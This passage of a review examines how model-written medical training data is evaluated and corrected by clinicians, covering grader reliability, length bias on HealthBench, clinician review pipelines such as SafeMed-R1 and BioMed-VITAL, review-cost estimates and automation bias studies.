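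Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated how much a model's measured sensitivity depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the labeler. In one example, 30 percent of patients had the disease, the labeler was 90 percent accurate on patients with and without it, and the tested model had a true sensitivity of 80 percent. Its apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 62 to 82 percent, depending only on how much its predictions overlapped with the labels. A student trained by the labeler would tend to score toward the high end, above an equally good model from elsewhere.

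A developer can create this problem by holding back part of a model-written dataset as a test. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues avoided it by using exam questions with human labels. But an automatic test also has to extract an option letter from the reply, which can fail. One of their student models, based on OLMo-2-32B, gained 4.9 points on these exams. The gain shrank to 1.7 points when they used a program that recognized more answer formats, because the original OLMo-2-32B had often chosen an option without stating it in the required way.

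### HealthBench and the effect of longer answers

On HealthBench, a language model grades replies against criteria that physicians wrote. For example, a criterion might award points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. Physicians therefore decide what a good reply should contain, and the benchmark can measure things an exam can't, such as whether a reply asks for missing information.

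The choice of grader can change the score considerably. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two models grade the same replies from gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9 percent and Qwen3-30B-A3B 69.3 percent. OpenAI had reported 53.0 percent for its own run of the model at a similar setting, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. But Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on a subset with broader criteria that several physicians had agreed on, so no fixed correction can make the scores comparable.

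Comparisons are more reliable when the same grader produces all the scores. On 29,511 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion, Gemma's agreement with individual physicians was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.67. This is good evidence that Gemma applies the broader criteria about as consistently as a physician does. But this agreement doesn't help catch a false statement that no criterion mentions, such as an invented side effect in an otherwise complete reply.

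Longer replies also tend to score higher, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. All six *MeditronFO* students wrote longer replies after training. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues adjusted the scores for length using the method in OpenAI's testing software, subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter replies.

| Model before training | Average reply, before and after (characters) | Gain | Gain after length adjustment |
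|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 3,250 → 5,061 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 1,644 → 5,023 | +16.1 | +6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 1,410 → 3,440 | +15.0 | +9.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 1,142 → 3,651 | +15.3 | +8.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2,233 → 4,534 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4,749 → 5,509 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

In the first four rows, length accounts for 39 to 62 percent of the gain. In the last two, the adjustment turns a gain into a loss. The adjustment could be too harsh, since a longer reply may include a warning that a patient needs. But the scores by category also suggest that the students learned to give more complete answers rather than to make far fewer mistakes. For the first four models, completeness rose by 19 to 32 points and accuracy by only 4 to 7.

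### AutoMOOVE and agreement on safety

AutoMOOVE uses a model to judge which of two answers a clinician would prefer. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues based it on a platform where clinicians write difficult cases and compare answers without knowing which model wrote each answer. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

Gemma-4-31B, used as a judge, agreed with clinicians at a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 on 576 pairs where they had all preferred the same answer or all called it a tie. These are the easier cases. Clinicians disagreed on more than half of the 1,325 pairs that at least two of them had reviewed. On the full set, Gemma's agreement with the majority was 0.36, compared with 0.31 for an individual clinician's agreement with the majority of the others. Gemma therefore seems to be about as good a guide to overall preference as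 one more clinician.

Safety is harder to judge. Gemma's kappa on which answer was safer was 0.31, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was also 0.31. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Gemma's covers only the pairs where the clinicians agreed about safety. Against every individual review, its kappa was 0.20. With so little agreement among the clinicians themselves, a safety score from AutoMOOVE can't show which of two models gives safer advice.

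GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested, had a lower kappa on the 576 pairs (0.40) than any of the smaller, freely downloadable judges. This is only one model on one task, but it is a reason to test even a generally capable judge against clinicians before relying on it.

Only three of the 1,325 pairs included an answer from a *MeditronFO* student, so the researchers validated the judge almost entirely on other models' answers. For some students, the results depended on which model was the judge. On the same set of answers, the EuroLLM-9B student won 34 percent of comparisons with its original model according to Qwen3.8-27B, 51 percent according to Gemma-4-31B and 71 percent according to Muse-Glimmer-30B, with ties counted as half a win.

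## Ways to bring clinicians into data generation

Clinicians can recognize errors that automatic checks miss, but they can't read every item. Developers have to decide when to involve clinicians and how to use their corrections.

Suppose a clinician reads 600 items from a dataset of 500,000 and corrects the same wrong dose in three of them. At that rate, about 2,500 items in the full dataset contain the error. If the developers only save the three corrected items, the review works as a filter, and nearly all of the errors remain. In an expert feedback loop, the developers find out why the teacher model wrote the wrong dose, change the process that produced it and replace all the affected items.

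A complete loop has six stages:

1. Sample: developers draw items for review, with extra items from high-risk topics.
2. Review: clinicians mark what is wrong and write a correction.
3. Diagnose: developers trace the error to a prompt, a source document or a gap in the teacher's knowledge.
4. Change: they revise the prompt, the source material or the rules for selecting items.
5. Regenerate: the teacher rewrites all the affected items, including those nobody reviewed.
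6. Retest: clinicians read a new sample, and developers test the student model on new cases.

Most projects include only some of these stages. They also differ in when clinicians act:

| When clinicians act | What they receive | What they produce | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | Draft prompts and sample questions | Better prompts | Every question the model writes from them |
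| During generation and selection | Pairs of model-written answers | Preferences and quality criteria | The examples in the prompt and the choice of items to keep |
| When models disagree | Conflicting answers to one question | Checked facts and a ranking | The disputed items |
| Step by step | Model-written notes | A list of error types | A model that scores each step of later notes |
| After generation | Finished items | Scores, edits and rejections | Often only the reviewed items |

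### Before generation: rewriting the prompts

For *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues convened a panel of four clinicians with experience in global health, humanitarian response, infectious disease, primary care, pediatrics and surgery. The clinicians read draft prompts and sample questions, pointed out problems and helped rewrite the prompts. Their review led to four changes:

- Treatments: the draft told the model to avoid "controversial, outdated, or unproven treatments", and the panel had this rule narrowed.
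- Context: the new prompts asked for details about the patient's circumstances and the course of the disease.
- Evidence: only the answers had to be evidence-based. The draft had required this of the questions too.
- Sources and wording: the developers excluded low-quality guideline sources and removed US-centric phrasing.

An older drug may be the only one a rural clinic can get. A model that avoids every outdated treatment could leave such drugs out of its cases or treat them as wrong answers. The final prompt for exam-style questions rules out only "scientifically controversial treatments". It still asks for "standard-of-care protocols", which differ between hospitals, so the change probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

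The change about evidence also makes sense, since people often ask questions based on false beliefs. A patient may ask which antibiotic will cure a cold, and a useful training item would pair that question with a correct answer.

One panel discussion influenced about 338,000 items in the final dataset through the new prompts. But it is easier to instruct a model through a prompt to include a patient's travel history than to supply every dose the model hasn't learned. Reviewing prompts is therefore best suited to problems of coverage, wording and local fit. Clinicians can also influence coverage by writing seed tasks, as one did for AlpaCare.

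Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues later completed part of a loop by changing the process after a clinician's audit, but only model judges checked the result.

### During generation: choosing examples and training a selector

Clinicians can also show the teacher what a good answer looks like. *Biomedical Visual Instruction Tuning with Clinician Preference Alignment* (Cui, Mao et al., 2024) did this for a model that answers questions about medical images. Its method, BioMed-VITAL, starts with images and captions from research papers, as LLaVA-Med did, but uses a teacher, GPT-4V, that can take images as input.

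1. A program grouped the images and captions by similarity, and the researchers sampled evenly from the groups to get varied examples.
2. GPT-4V wrote questions about each sample and two answers to each question. Clinicians chose the better answer, kept both or rejected both.
3. For each new image, GPT-4V received ten of the approved examples, two for each of five image types, and wrote a conversation about the image.
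4. A smaller selection model scored the new items, and the researchers kept those with the highest scores.

The selection model needed far more judgments than the clinicians could provide. Cui and colleagues therefore had GPT-4V score other items from 0 to 10, using criteria based on faults the clinicians cared about, such as missing information, recognition errors and a lack of medical precision. The training data contained 400 of these model judgments for every human one. For each pair of items, training reduced this loss:

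loss = −w log σ(f(x))

- x is the preferred item in the pair, and f(x) is the selection model's score for it.
- σ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.
- w is a weight that can give the clinicians' choices more influence.

Minimizing the loss raises the preferred item's score but doesn't directly lower the other item's score, so the items that win the most comparisons should end up with the highest scores.

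The best weight was 400, which gave the human and model judgments about equal influence overall. With this weight, the selection model reached 66.7 percent accuracy on a test set of clinicians' judgments, compared with 61.6 percent at a weight of 1. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with the weight, and it fell to 56.3 percent at 600, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The selection model agreed with clinicians better than GPT-4V did.

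Cui and colleagues then trained student models with 13 billion parameters on different versions of the data. GPT-4V graded the models' replies to 193 questions about 50 new images, relative to its own reference answers.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med's data | 57.9 |
| New data with no clinician input | 64.2 |
| New data with clinician-chosen examples only | 65.7 |
| New data with the selection model only | 66.3 |
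| New data with both | 68.6 |
| Both, but only the top 80% of items | 68.3 |
| Both, but only the top 10% of items | 63.1 |

The full method scored 10.7 points higher than LLaVA-Med. The two clinician-guided steps added 4.5 of those points. The other 6.2 came without clinician input, probably in part because the new teacher model had access to the images. These results are encouraging, but GPT-4V graded them and also wrote the training data and supplied most of the preferences.

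The student had mixed results on questions from outside the project. After further training on VQA-RAD, it answered 84.6 percent of the closed questions correctly, compared with 77.9 percent for a LLaVA-Med model of the same size. On closed questions about pathology images, it scored 91.4 percent, slightly below LLaVA-Med's 92.4 percent.

BioMed-VITAL counts as a feedback loop because the clinicians' choices changed how GPT-4V wrote later items and which ones the researchers kept. But the loop ran only once, and choosing one answer over another doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one. If both answers recommend the same outdated treatment and a clinician picks the clearer one, the process learns to favor clear writing and may keep the outdated treatment. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations and low-quality items may remain after selection.

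### By disagreement: reviewing what models can't settle

Another way to save clinicians' time is to show them only the items on which models disagree. ByteDance's health team did this for *MedXIAOHE* (2026), a model that interprets medical text and images. They gave several independent models the same image and question and measured how well the answers agreed. If the models disagreed substantially, or if key medical findings remained uncertain, the team sent the item to annotators with medical training. The annotators checked the facts and ranked the answers, and the rankings became training data.

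Sending annotators only the questions on which models disagree can miss the errors that models share. Suppose two models are both wrong on 500 of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. If they choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, they would agree on 300 wrong answers, and no annotator would see them. Developers can find some of these errors by also sending annotators a random sample of the questions on which the models agree.

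The MedXIAOHE team used human corrections more broadly, to help select image captions that no annotator had read. Annotators marked errors in a sample of model-written captions, including missed findings, wrong identifications and claims that went beyond the evidence. The team turned these errors into scoring criteria and trained a model to apply them to the other captions.

For other image questions, physicians labeled the images, and language models wrote questions and answers from the labels. A specialist model then answered each question several times. If every answer was wrong, the developers sampled more answers or had a physician review the item. This lets a physician keep correct questions that a filter like the one in *MeditronFO* would discard.

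### By step: naming the errors

A clinician can also describe a type of error so that a model can learn to find it elsewhere. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, used this approach for notes that models write from conversations between doctors and patients. They focused on the part of the note that assesses each problem and plans its treatment. Clinical experts who had reviewed model-written notes named three common errors:

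- Factual inaccuracy: the note gets a detail from the conversation wrong.
- Hallucination: the note adds something the conversation never mentioned.
- Unhelpfulness: the note is vague, confusing or short of important detail.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote examples of three types of error, and physicians on the research team inspected them. A program then swapped these errors into reference notes. It also created a fourth type, incompleteness, by deleting some sentences and whole problems. From 1,272 conversations, the researchers made 9,680 flawed notes with an average of almost five errors each. Because they knew where every error was, nobody had to label the notes line by line.

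They used this data to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step of a text is correct. Most steps were single sentences. Others checked whether the note had left anything out, so that the model wouldn't favor short, incomplete notes. The score for the whole note is the product of the probabilities:

note score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A note with ten steps, each with a probability of 0.95, scores about 0.60. If one of those steps falls to 0.01, the score drops to about 0.006, so a single serious error can give an otherwise good note a very low score. In one example, a patient with neck pain after a car accident was supposed to return in a week, but the follow-up in the flawed note was a month. The model assigned that step a probability of 0.0067.

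Wang and colleagues tested the reward model on notes from a different language model, with 80 conversations per test. It picked the reference note over flawed versions 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that had written the training errors. Among three candidates, it picked the note that physicians preferred 56.2 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for Gemini and 33 percent by chance. Gemini trailed by only four notes in the first test and five in the second.

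The first test used artificial errors like those in the training data, so the 98.8 percent may not apply to the mistakes models make on their own. In a separate study, nine physicians compared notes that different versions of the reward model had each picked from 2,000 candidates. Versions that did well on both tests picked better notes than versions that did poorly on both. A developer could use a similar model to choose training answers, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

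The method depends heavily on the reference notes. An earlier Gemini model wrote most of them, following a format that physicians had recommended, and the training data labeled every step in them as correct. If the notes contained a systematic error, the reward model would learn to score that error as correct. The list of error types also needs updating as clinicians find new problems, and Wang and colleagues recommend extending it before anyone uses the model in practice.

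### After generation: SafeMed-R1's review

Clinicians reviewed finished items on a much larger scale for *SafeMed-R1*, a Chinese medical model. The project started with 362,130 questions and answers with model-written reasoning, and recruited 160 physicians from 14 specialties for two months. Ten percent of the reviewers were chief medical officers, 43 percent were residents in at least their third year, and 47 percent were residents in their first or second year.

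The review had five steps:

1. Physicians checked whether each answer was relevant, correct and sufficient, and gave it a 1 or a 0.
2. Licensed experts scored the reasoning on five criteria.
3. Reviewers rewrote reasoning that fell short of full marks. They discarded items with a wrong label, several correct options or an invalid question, and recorded the reason.
4. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question up to five times. If it failed every time, as it did for 6.4 percent of items, at least two licensed clinicians reviewed the item. If the experts couldn't agree, they removed or rewrote it.
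5. Auditors sampled each batch and sent it back if fewer than 95 percent of the items met the standard.

| Criterion | Possible scores | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 0, 1 or 2 | 0.44% scored 0 |
| Reasoning structure | 0 or 1 | 94.2% scored 1 |
| Completeness of information | 0 or 1 | 94.6% scored 1 |
| Terminology | 0, 1 or 2 | 92.1% scored 2 |
| Clinical usefulness | 0, 1 or 2 | 96.4% scored 2 |

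About 94 percent of the items in *SafeMed-R1* seem to have received full marks for structure and completeness. They scored 1, and the reviewers' guide defines no higher score for these two criteria. However, the paper's main text describes a scale from 0 to 2 for all five criteria, and the paper treats the many scores of 1 as signs of weakness.

The reported totals are also inconsistent. The project kept 311,088 of its 362,130 candidates, so it dropped 51,042, or 14 percent. But *SafeMed-R1* reports that "among retained items", 81 percent needed no edits, 16 percent were revised and 3 percent were removed. Retained items can't include removed ones, and if the 3 percent instead refers to all candidates, about 351,000 should have remained.

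Another total may explain the mismatch. *SafeMed-R1* elsewhere gives the size of the reasoning dataset as 320,710, and removing 3 percent of that leaves 311,089, one more than the number retained. The paper doesn't confirm it, but an early step may have dropped about 41,000 candidates, and the percentages may apply to the remaining 320,710. In that case, reviewers would have revised about 51,000 items and left about 260,000 unchanged.

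### Turning edit records into a loop

Each item in *SafeMed-R1* has a record of its scores, edits and any expert decision about a dispute. If the student model later recommends a dangerous drug combination, developers can find the training items about those drugs and see what reviewers changed and which items they accepted unchanged.

As described, the review is mainly a filter. Its edits repaired individual items, but *SafeMed-R1* doesn't report using them to change the prompts or the model that wrote the reasoning. To use the edits to improve later generation, developers could count them by topic and type. Three corrected doses for unrelated drugs may be random errors, but thirty corrections of the same dose probably indicate a systematic one. Developers could use the corrected passages in the endoscopy dataset by Oli and colleagues in the same way.

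Some edits reflect a doctor's taste in writing, and developers need to separate these from medical corrections. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) does this with simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. A language model first revises a draft's clinical content to match a summary that a clinician wrote for the same patient. It then revises the draft to match the clinician's structure and style without changing the content. About 23 to 32 percent of the edit operations correct omissions. Real edits would probably be harder to sort, because a doctor can correct a fact and rephrase the sentence in the same edit.

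Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a complete loop in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They focused on US cancer guidelines, which change often. For example, the latest version favors immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment for one kind of inoperable thyroid cancer over the whole-body scan that used to be routine.

The researchers asked the student model whether each current recommendation was correct. When it rejected one, they recorded the alternative it gave and had it explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote training cases that contrasted the two. After each round, clinicians reviewed a 10 percent sample that covered the different groups of items. They checked that each case was plausible, the answer agreed with the guideline and the wrong options were clinically meaningful. The researchers used the clinicians'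 comments to revise the prompts, regenerated the items and repeated the process until the quality was stable.

In the final audit, 94.8 percent of the reviewed items passed, and the researchers revised or removed the rest. If the unreviewed items failed at the same rate, about one in 20 would still contain a fault. But each clinician's comment could improve the whole next round, including the 90 percent of items that the clinicians didn't read.

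Some developers give the reviewer's job to a model. In *MedEvo* (2026), a planning model receives the student model's results on 5,000 fixed questions, with the errors sorted into four families and 20 subtypes. It uses these results to choose which kinds of training items to repair next, and it has to keep the test questions out of the training data. However, the survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that a model reviewer can miss the same errors as the generator.

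### A worked example: a child's antibiotic dose

For many ear infections in children, US guidance recommends 80 to 90 milligrams of amoxicillin per kilogram of body weight per day, divided into two doses. Suppose a teacher model systematically treats the daily amount as a single dose and recommends 90 milligrams per kilogram twice a day. A child who weighs 10 kilograms would get 900 milligrams each time instead of 450.

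The dataset has 500,000 items, and 2,000 of them are about this treatment. A random sample of 600 items would contain two or three of these on average, with a 9 percent chance of containing none. The developers therefore add 100 items about children's doses to the sample. A pediatrician finds the doubled dose in seven of them, and a search of the full dataset finds it in 1,700 items.

**Tracing the cause.** The developers ask the teacher to calculate the dose for 20 new children of different weights. It doubles the dose for 17 of them, so a majority vote won't remove the error. They then change one thing at a time to find the cause.

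| Test | Result that would identify the cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the prompt's instructions about doses | The error disappears | Rewrite the instructions |
| Compare items from different source documents | Only one document leads to the error | Correct or remove the document |
| Give the teacher the current guideline | The teacher gives the right dose | Supply the guideline for every such case |
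| Have the teacher repeat the calculation with the guideline | The error remains | Use a calculator program or a clinician's answer |

In this example, the teacher still doubles the dose for 16 of the 20 children after the developers remove the instructions, and the error appears with every source document. With the guideline in the prompt, it gets all 20 doses right. The most likely cause is a gap in the teacher's knowledge.

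**Correcting the rule.** The pediatrician writes a rule that names the drug, the infection and the unit, and a pharmacist checks it. A general instruction to halve children's doses would create new errors, because the usual 10 milligrams per kilogram of ibuprofen is already a single dose. The developers include both that drug and ibuprofen in the prompt so that the teacher model has to distinguish a daily amount from a single dose.

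The experiment by Huang and colleagues supports using contrasting cases. They presented the same guideline updates in four formats and trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each. The format in which several related cases shared one list of possible answers raised accuracy on new cancer-staging cases from 57.6 to 64.8 percent. The other three formats, which presented one case at a time, reached 61.5 to 62.7 percent.

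**Regenerating the data.** The teacher model rewrites all 2,000 amoxicillin items, and the developers delete the old versions so that the student doesn't learn both doses. They also check for the same mistake in other drugs dosed per kilogram per day. Then they train a new student from the original model, because the current one has already learned the wrong dose.

The developers then test the new student on 60 amoxicillin cases that were not used in the correction. Even if it gets them all right, its true error rate could be as high as about 5 percent. They also test it on ibuprofen and other single-dose drugs to see whether it wrongly applies the new rule to them. The pediatrician reads a fresh sample of the regenerated items.

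Clinicians may also need to correct the tests used to evaluate a model. After Huang and colleagues trained their model on current guidelines, its accuracy on new lung cancer cases rose from 44.8 to 58.4 percent. Its accuracy fell from 32.7 to 23.2 percent on the lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE, an older test whose answer key is largely out of date. The old key may not explain the whole drop, because the two tests use different kinds of questions. But a developer who relied on MedGUIDE alone could have rejected a useful correction. Clinicians who change a rule should therefore also check the answer keys that depend on it.

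## What expert review costs, what it misses and whether it helps

In the amoxicillin example, a pediatrician read 100 extra items and the developers replaced 2,000. But a large dataset also contains many unrelated errors that no single rule will fix, so developers have to decide how many items clinicians should read and correct one by one. The benefit depends on four numbers:

- e is the share of items with an error before the review.
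- r is the share of items that clinicians read.
- d is the share of the errors in those items that they find and fix.
- f is the share of good items that they make wrong.

If clinicians read a random selection, the share of items with an error afterward is:

errors left = e(1 − r·d) + (1 − e)·r·f

The first term covers the errors that nobody read or noticed, and the second covers the errors that reviewers added.

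The 16.7 percent of items that the clinician rejected in the *MeditronFO* audit can serve as e, though the final dataset is probably cleaner. Nobody has measured d or f for this kind of review, so suppose that clinicians fix 70 percent of the errors they read and spoil 1 percent of the good items. At two minutes per item, a review of the 533,888 items would have these results:

| What clinicians read | Items with an error afterward | Clinicians' time |
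|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7% | None |
| A random tenth | 15.6% | 1,800 hours |
| A random 43% | 12.0% | 7,700 hours |
| The 43% that a model judge flags | 6.5% | 7,700 hours |
| Everything | 5.8% | 17,800 hours |

One clinician would need about ten years to read every item. The better of the two model judges flagged most of the bad items, so reading only the items it flagged would take less than half as long and leave almost as few errors.

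The screening result is based on only 60 items. If the judge catches 60 percent of bad items, which the data can't rule out, about 10 percent of the dataset would still be wrong after review. If it catches 98 percent, 5.5 percent would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that clinicians are equally good at finding flagged and unflagged errors.

Review costs much more than generation. If a clinician costs $100 an hour, a two-minute review of one item costs $3.33, about 30 times the 11 cents per item that Wu and colleagues spent on GPT-4o's explanations. A full review would take 17,800 hours and cost about $1.8 million. The clinicians who helped Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues were volunteers, but it would be hard to find volunteers for that many hours.

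Two minutes may also be too short to check an answer. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons spent an average of 28 seconds checking and editing a draft from GPT-4o, and 52 seconds writing an answer from scratch. But the drafts averaged 356 characters, and the *MeditronFO* student models wrote replies about ten to fifteen times as long on HealthBench. The answers those models trained on are probably long too.

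Studies of messages to real patients differ on whether editing drafts saves time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations, that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Editing a long explanation with several errors could also take longer than writing a new one.

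### What random samples are for

Reviewing a random tenth of the dataset takes 1,800 hours and lowers the error rate by only about one percentage point. Random review is therefore a poor way to clean a dataset, but it works well for estimating the error rate, since reviewing 600 random items takes about 20 hours and gives the rate to within roughly three percentage points. Developers who rely on a model judge also need to review a random sample of the items it didn't flag to learn what it misses.

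Reviewing a sample can also help developers repair the process that wrote the data. In the amoxicillin example, clinicians read 700 items, which would take about 23 hours at two minutes each. At the error and detection rates above, correcting those items one by one would fix about 80. Tracing a single systematic error led to the replacement of 1,700 wrong doses. Developers would also need time to find the cause and test the repair, but looking for patterns in a sample is still much more effective than correcting its items individually.

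### Choosing which items clinicians read

Active learning is a set of methods for finding the examples that are most worth an expert's time. One of the oldest, uncertainty sampling, selects the questions on which a model is least sure of its answer. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, applied it to data written by a teacher model. The student answers each question, and the researchers calculate how unlikely it considered its own words:

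uncertainty = −(1/n) Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yⱼ is the j-th word fragment of the student's answer, and n is the number of fragments. The uncertainty is near zero when the student assigns each fragment a probability close to 1. In each round, the researchers took 1,000 high-scoring questions and had a teacher write a new question and answer based on each one. They then retrained the student from scratch on everything the teacher had written so far.

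On four sets of math and logic problems, uncertainty sampling was cheaper than having a large model judge the student's answers and at least as efficient. The new questions resembled the ones they came from, so questions that were hard for the student led to more hard questions. A medical developer could use the same uncertainty score to choose items for clinicians to correct, then give the corrected items to the teacher as examples.

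Uncertainty sampling selects items that the student can learn from, which may not be the items with errors. A student that has wrongly learned to add azithromycin when treating gonorrhea will be confident about it, so uncertainty sampling would skip those items. Kessler and colleagues also tested a method called BADGE, which looks for examples that the student is uncertain about and that differ from one another. Variety is useful in a review because developers learn little from seeing the same mistake many times.

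Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend choosing cases for review by how models and people tend to fail, instead of reviewing a fixed share. Reviewers would see any case where the model gives different answers on repeated runs, cites a source that doesn't support its claim or accepts an unsafe assumption, as well as rare, unusual and urgent cases. Their advice is for hospitals that use AI, but it also applies well to training data. They haven't tested it against uniform review, and they name that comparison as the natural next study.

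Developers should also consider how much harm an error could do. A clinician should review an item with a 5 percent chance of containing a tenfold overdose before one with a 30 percent chance of vague wording.

Clinicians can also work on rules that apply to every item. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians refined grading criteria that a model had drafted for 7,034 examples, and the researchers condensed these into 119 general principles for supervising other answers. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 33.4 percent on the hard part of HealthBench, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This uses experts efficiently, but HealthBench also grades replies against criteria from physicians, so the training may have prepared the model especially well for that kind of test.

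### Errors that reviewers miss

*SafeMed-R1* retained only items that at least two licensed clinicians had approved. For 311,088 items and 160 physicians, that is about 3,900 approvals per physician in two months, or 65 a day with no days off. At two minutes per item, each physician would have spent more than two hours a day reading, not counting rewriting, disputes or rejected items. Reviewers working at that pace will probably miss some errors, and a second approval helps less if both are in a hurry.

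A study of patient messages suggests that a detection rate of 70 percent may be too optimistic. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the experiment, which Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the errors. At least 13 of the 20 missed each faulty draft, and only one addressed all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

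If clinicians found only a third of the errors in the *MeditronFO* items, a full review would leave about 12 percent of the items wrong instead of 5.8 percent. Clinicians reviewing training data might find more, because the physicians in this experiment were replying to patients, and a reviewer whose only job is to look for errors may read more critically. Four faulty drafts are also too few to represent medical errors in general.

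Some reviewers notice a problem and leave it alone. In the cataract study, the surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. One surgeon would have said to wait two weeks before washing the hair, but he left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong." This is harmless if either answer is safe. But if a teacher model writes the same advice in hundreds of training items and reviewers pass it each time, the student model will learn it as the standard answer.

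The same study provides good evidence for editing. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. Fourteen of the 144 answers written from scratch received a harmful rating, compared with seven of the edited drafts. Doctors who write everything themselves also make mistakes and leave things out, so their answers aren't a perfect standard.

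In a third version of the task, the surgeons gave GPT-4o instructions and it revised the draft. Reviewers found these answers the least harmful, rating them harmful five times. But revising a draft that needed changes took 85 seconds on average, longer than writing an answer from scratch, and two answers needed seven rounds of instructions. Developers who plan to have the teacher model carry out clinicians' corrections should therefore allow time for checking the result.

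### How a draft can influence its reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can cause reviewers to miss errors they know enough to catch, because reading a confidently worded wrong answer can change their minds.

In a randomized trial published in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians. They gave 44 physicians six fictional cases and the option of consulting GPT-4o. The model's advice was error-free for one group and contained serious errors, inserted by the researchers, for the other. Although all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, according to Amoei and colleagues. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those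 who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
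|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. A reviewer of training data could develop similar trust in the teacher, since most of its items are good and a long run of good items makes it easy to stop looking closely.

Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations with help from a model, which was wrong in 120 of them. Only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting the model's error, and the model made the pathologists more accurate overall, possibly because they could check its suggestions against the tissue slide. Reviewers of training data often have only the teacher model's text, so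 giving them the guideline or patient record as well may help.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for visits to specialists. Researchers couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors weren't copying its assessments, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

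Developers can change the interface so that clinicians record their own judgment before they see the model's, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. For training data, a clinician could answer the question first and then compare that answer with the teacher model's. This takes longer, so it probably makes sense only for a sample of the data or for dangerous topics.

The order in which the clinician and the model answer also affects the model's diagnoses. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. The model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. A developer who uses a model to check clinicians' corrections should therefore hide the corrections until the model has answered.

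Another option is to warn reviewers about particular items. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. The method needs no extra experts because three models from different families rated the advice. One group of physicians saw the average rating as a number and a traffic light, along with ChatGPT's usual accuracy. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method could backfire on errors that all the models share, because a green light would make the wrong answer look safer.

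### When experts disagree

The formula treats each item as either right or wrong, but two qualified clinicians can disagree about which it is. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) shows how much apparent correction is really a difference between clinicians. Physicians supervised simulated consultations and could edit the messages to patients. g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients, wrote some of the messages, and clinicians doing the same job wrote others.

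| Who wrote the message | Supervisor saw a clinically significant reason to edit |
|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 45% |
| Primary care physicians | 42% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 55% |

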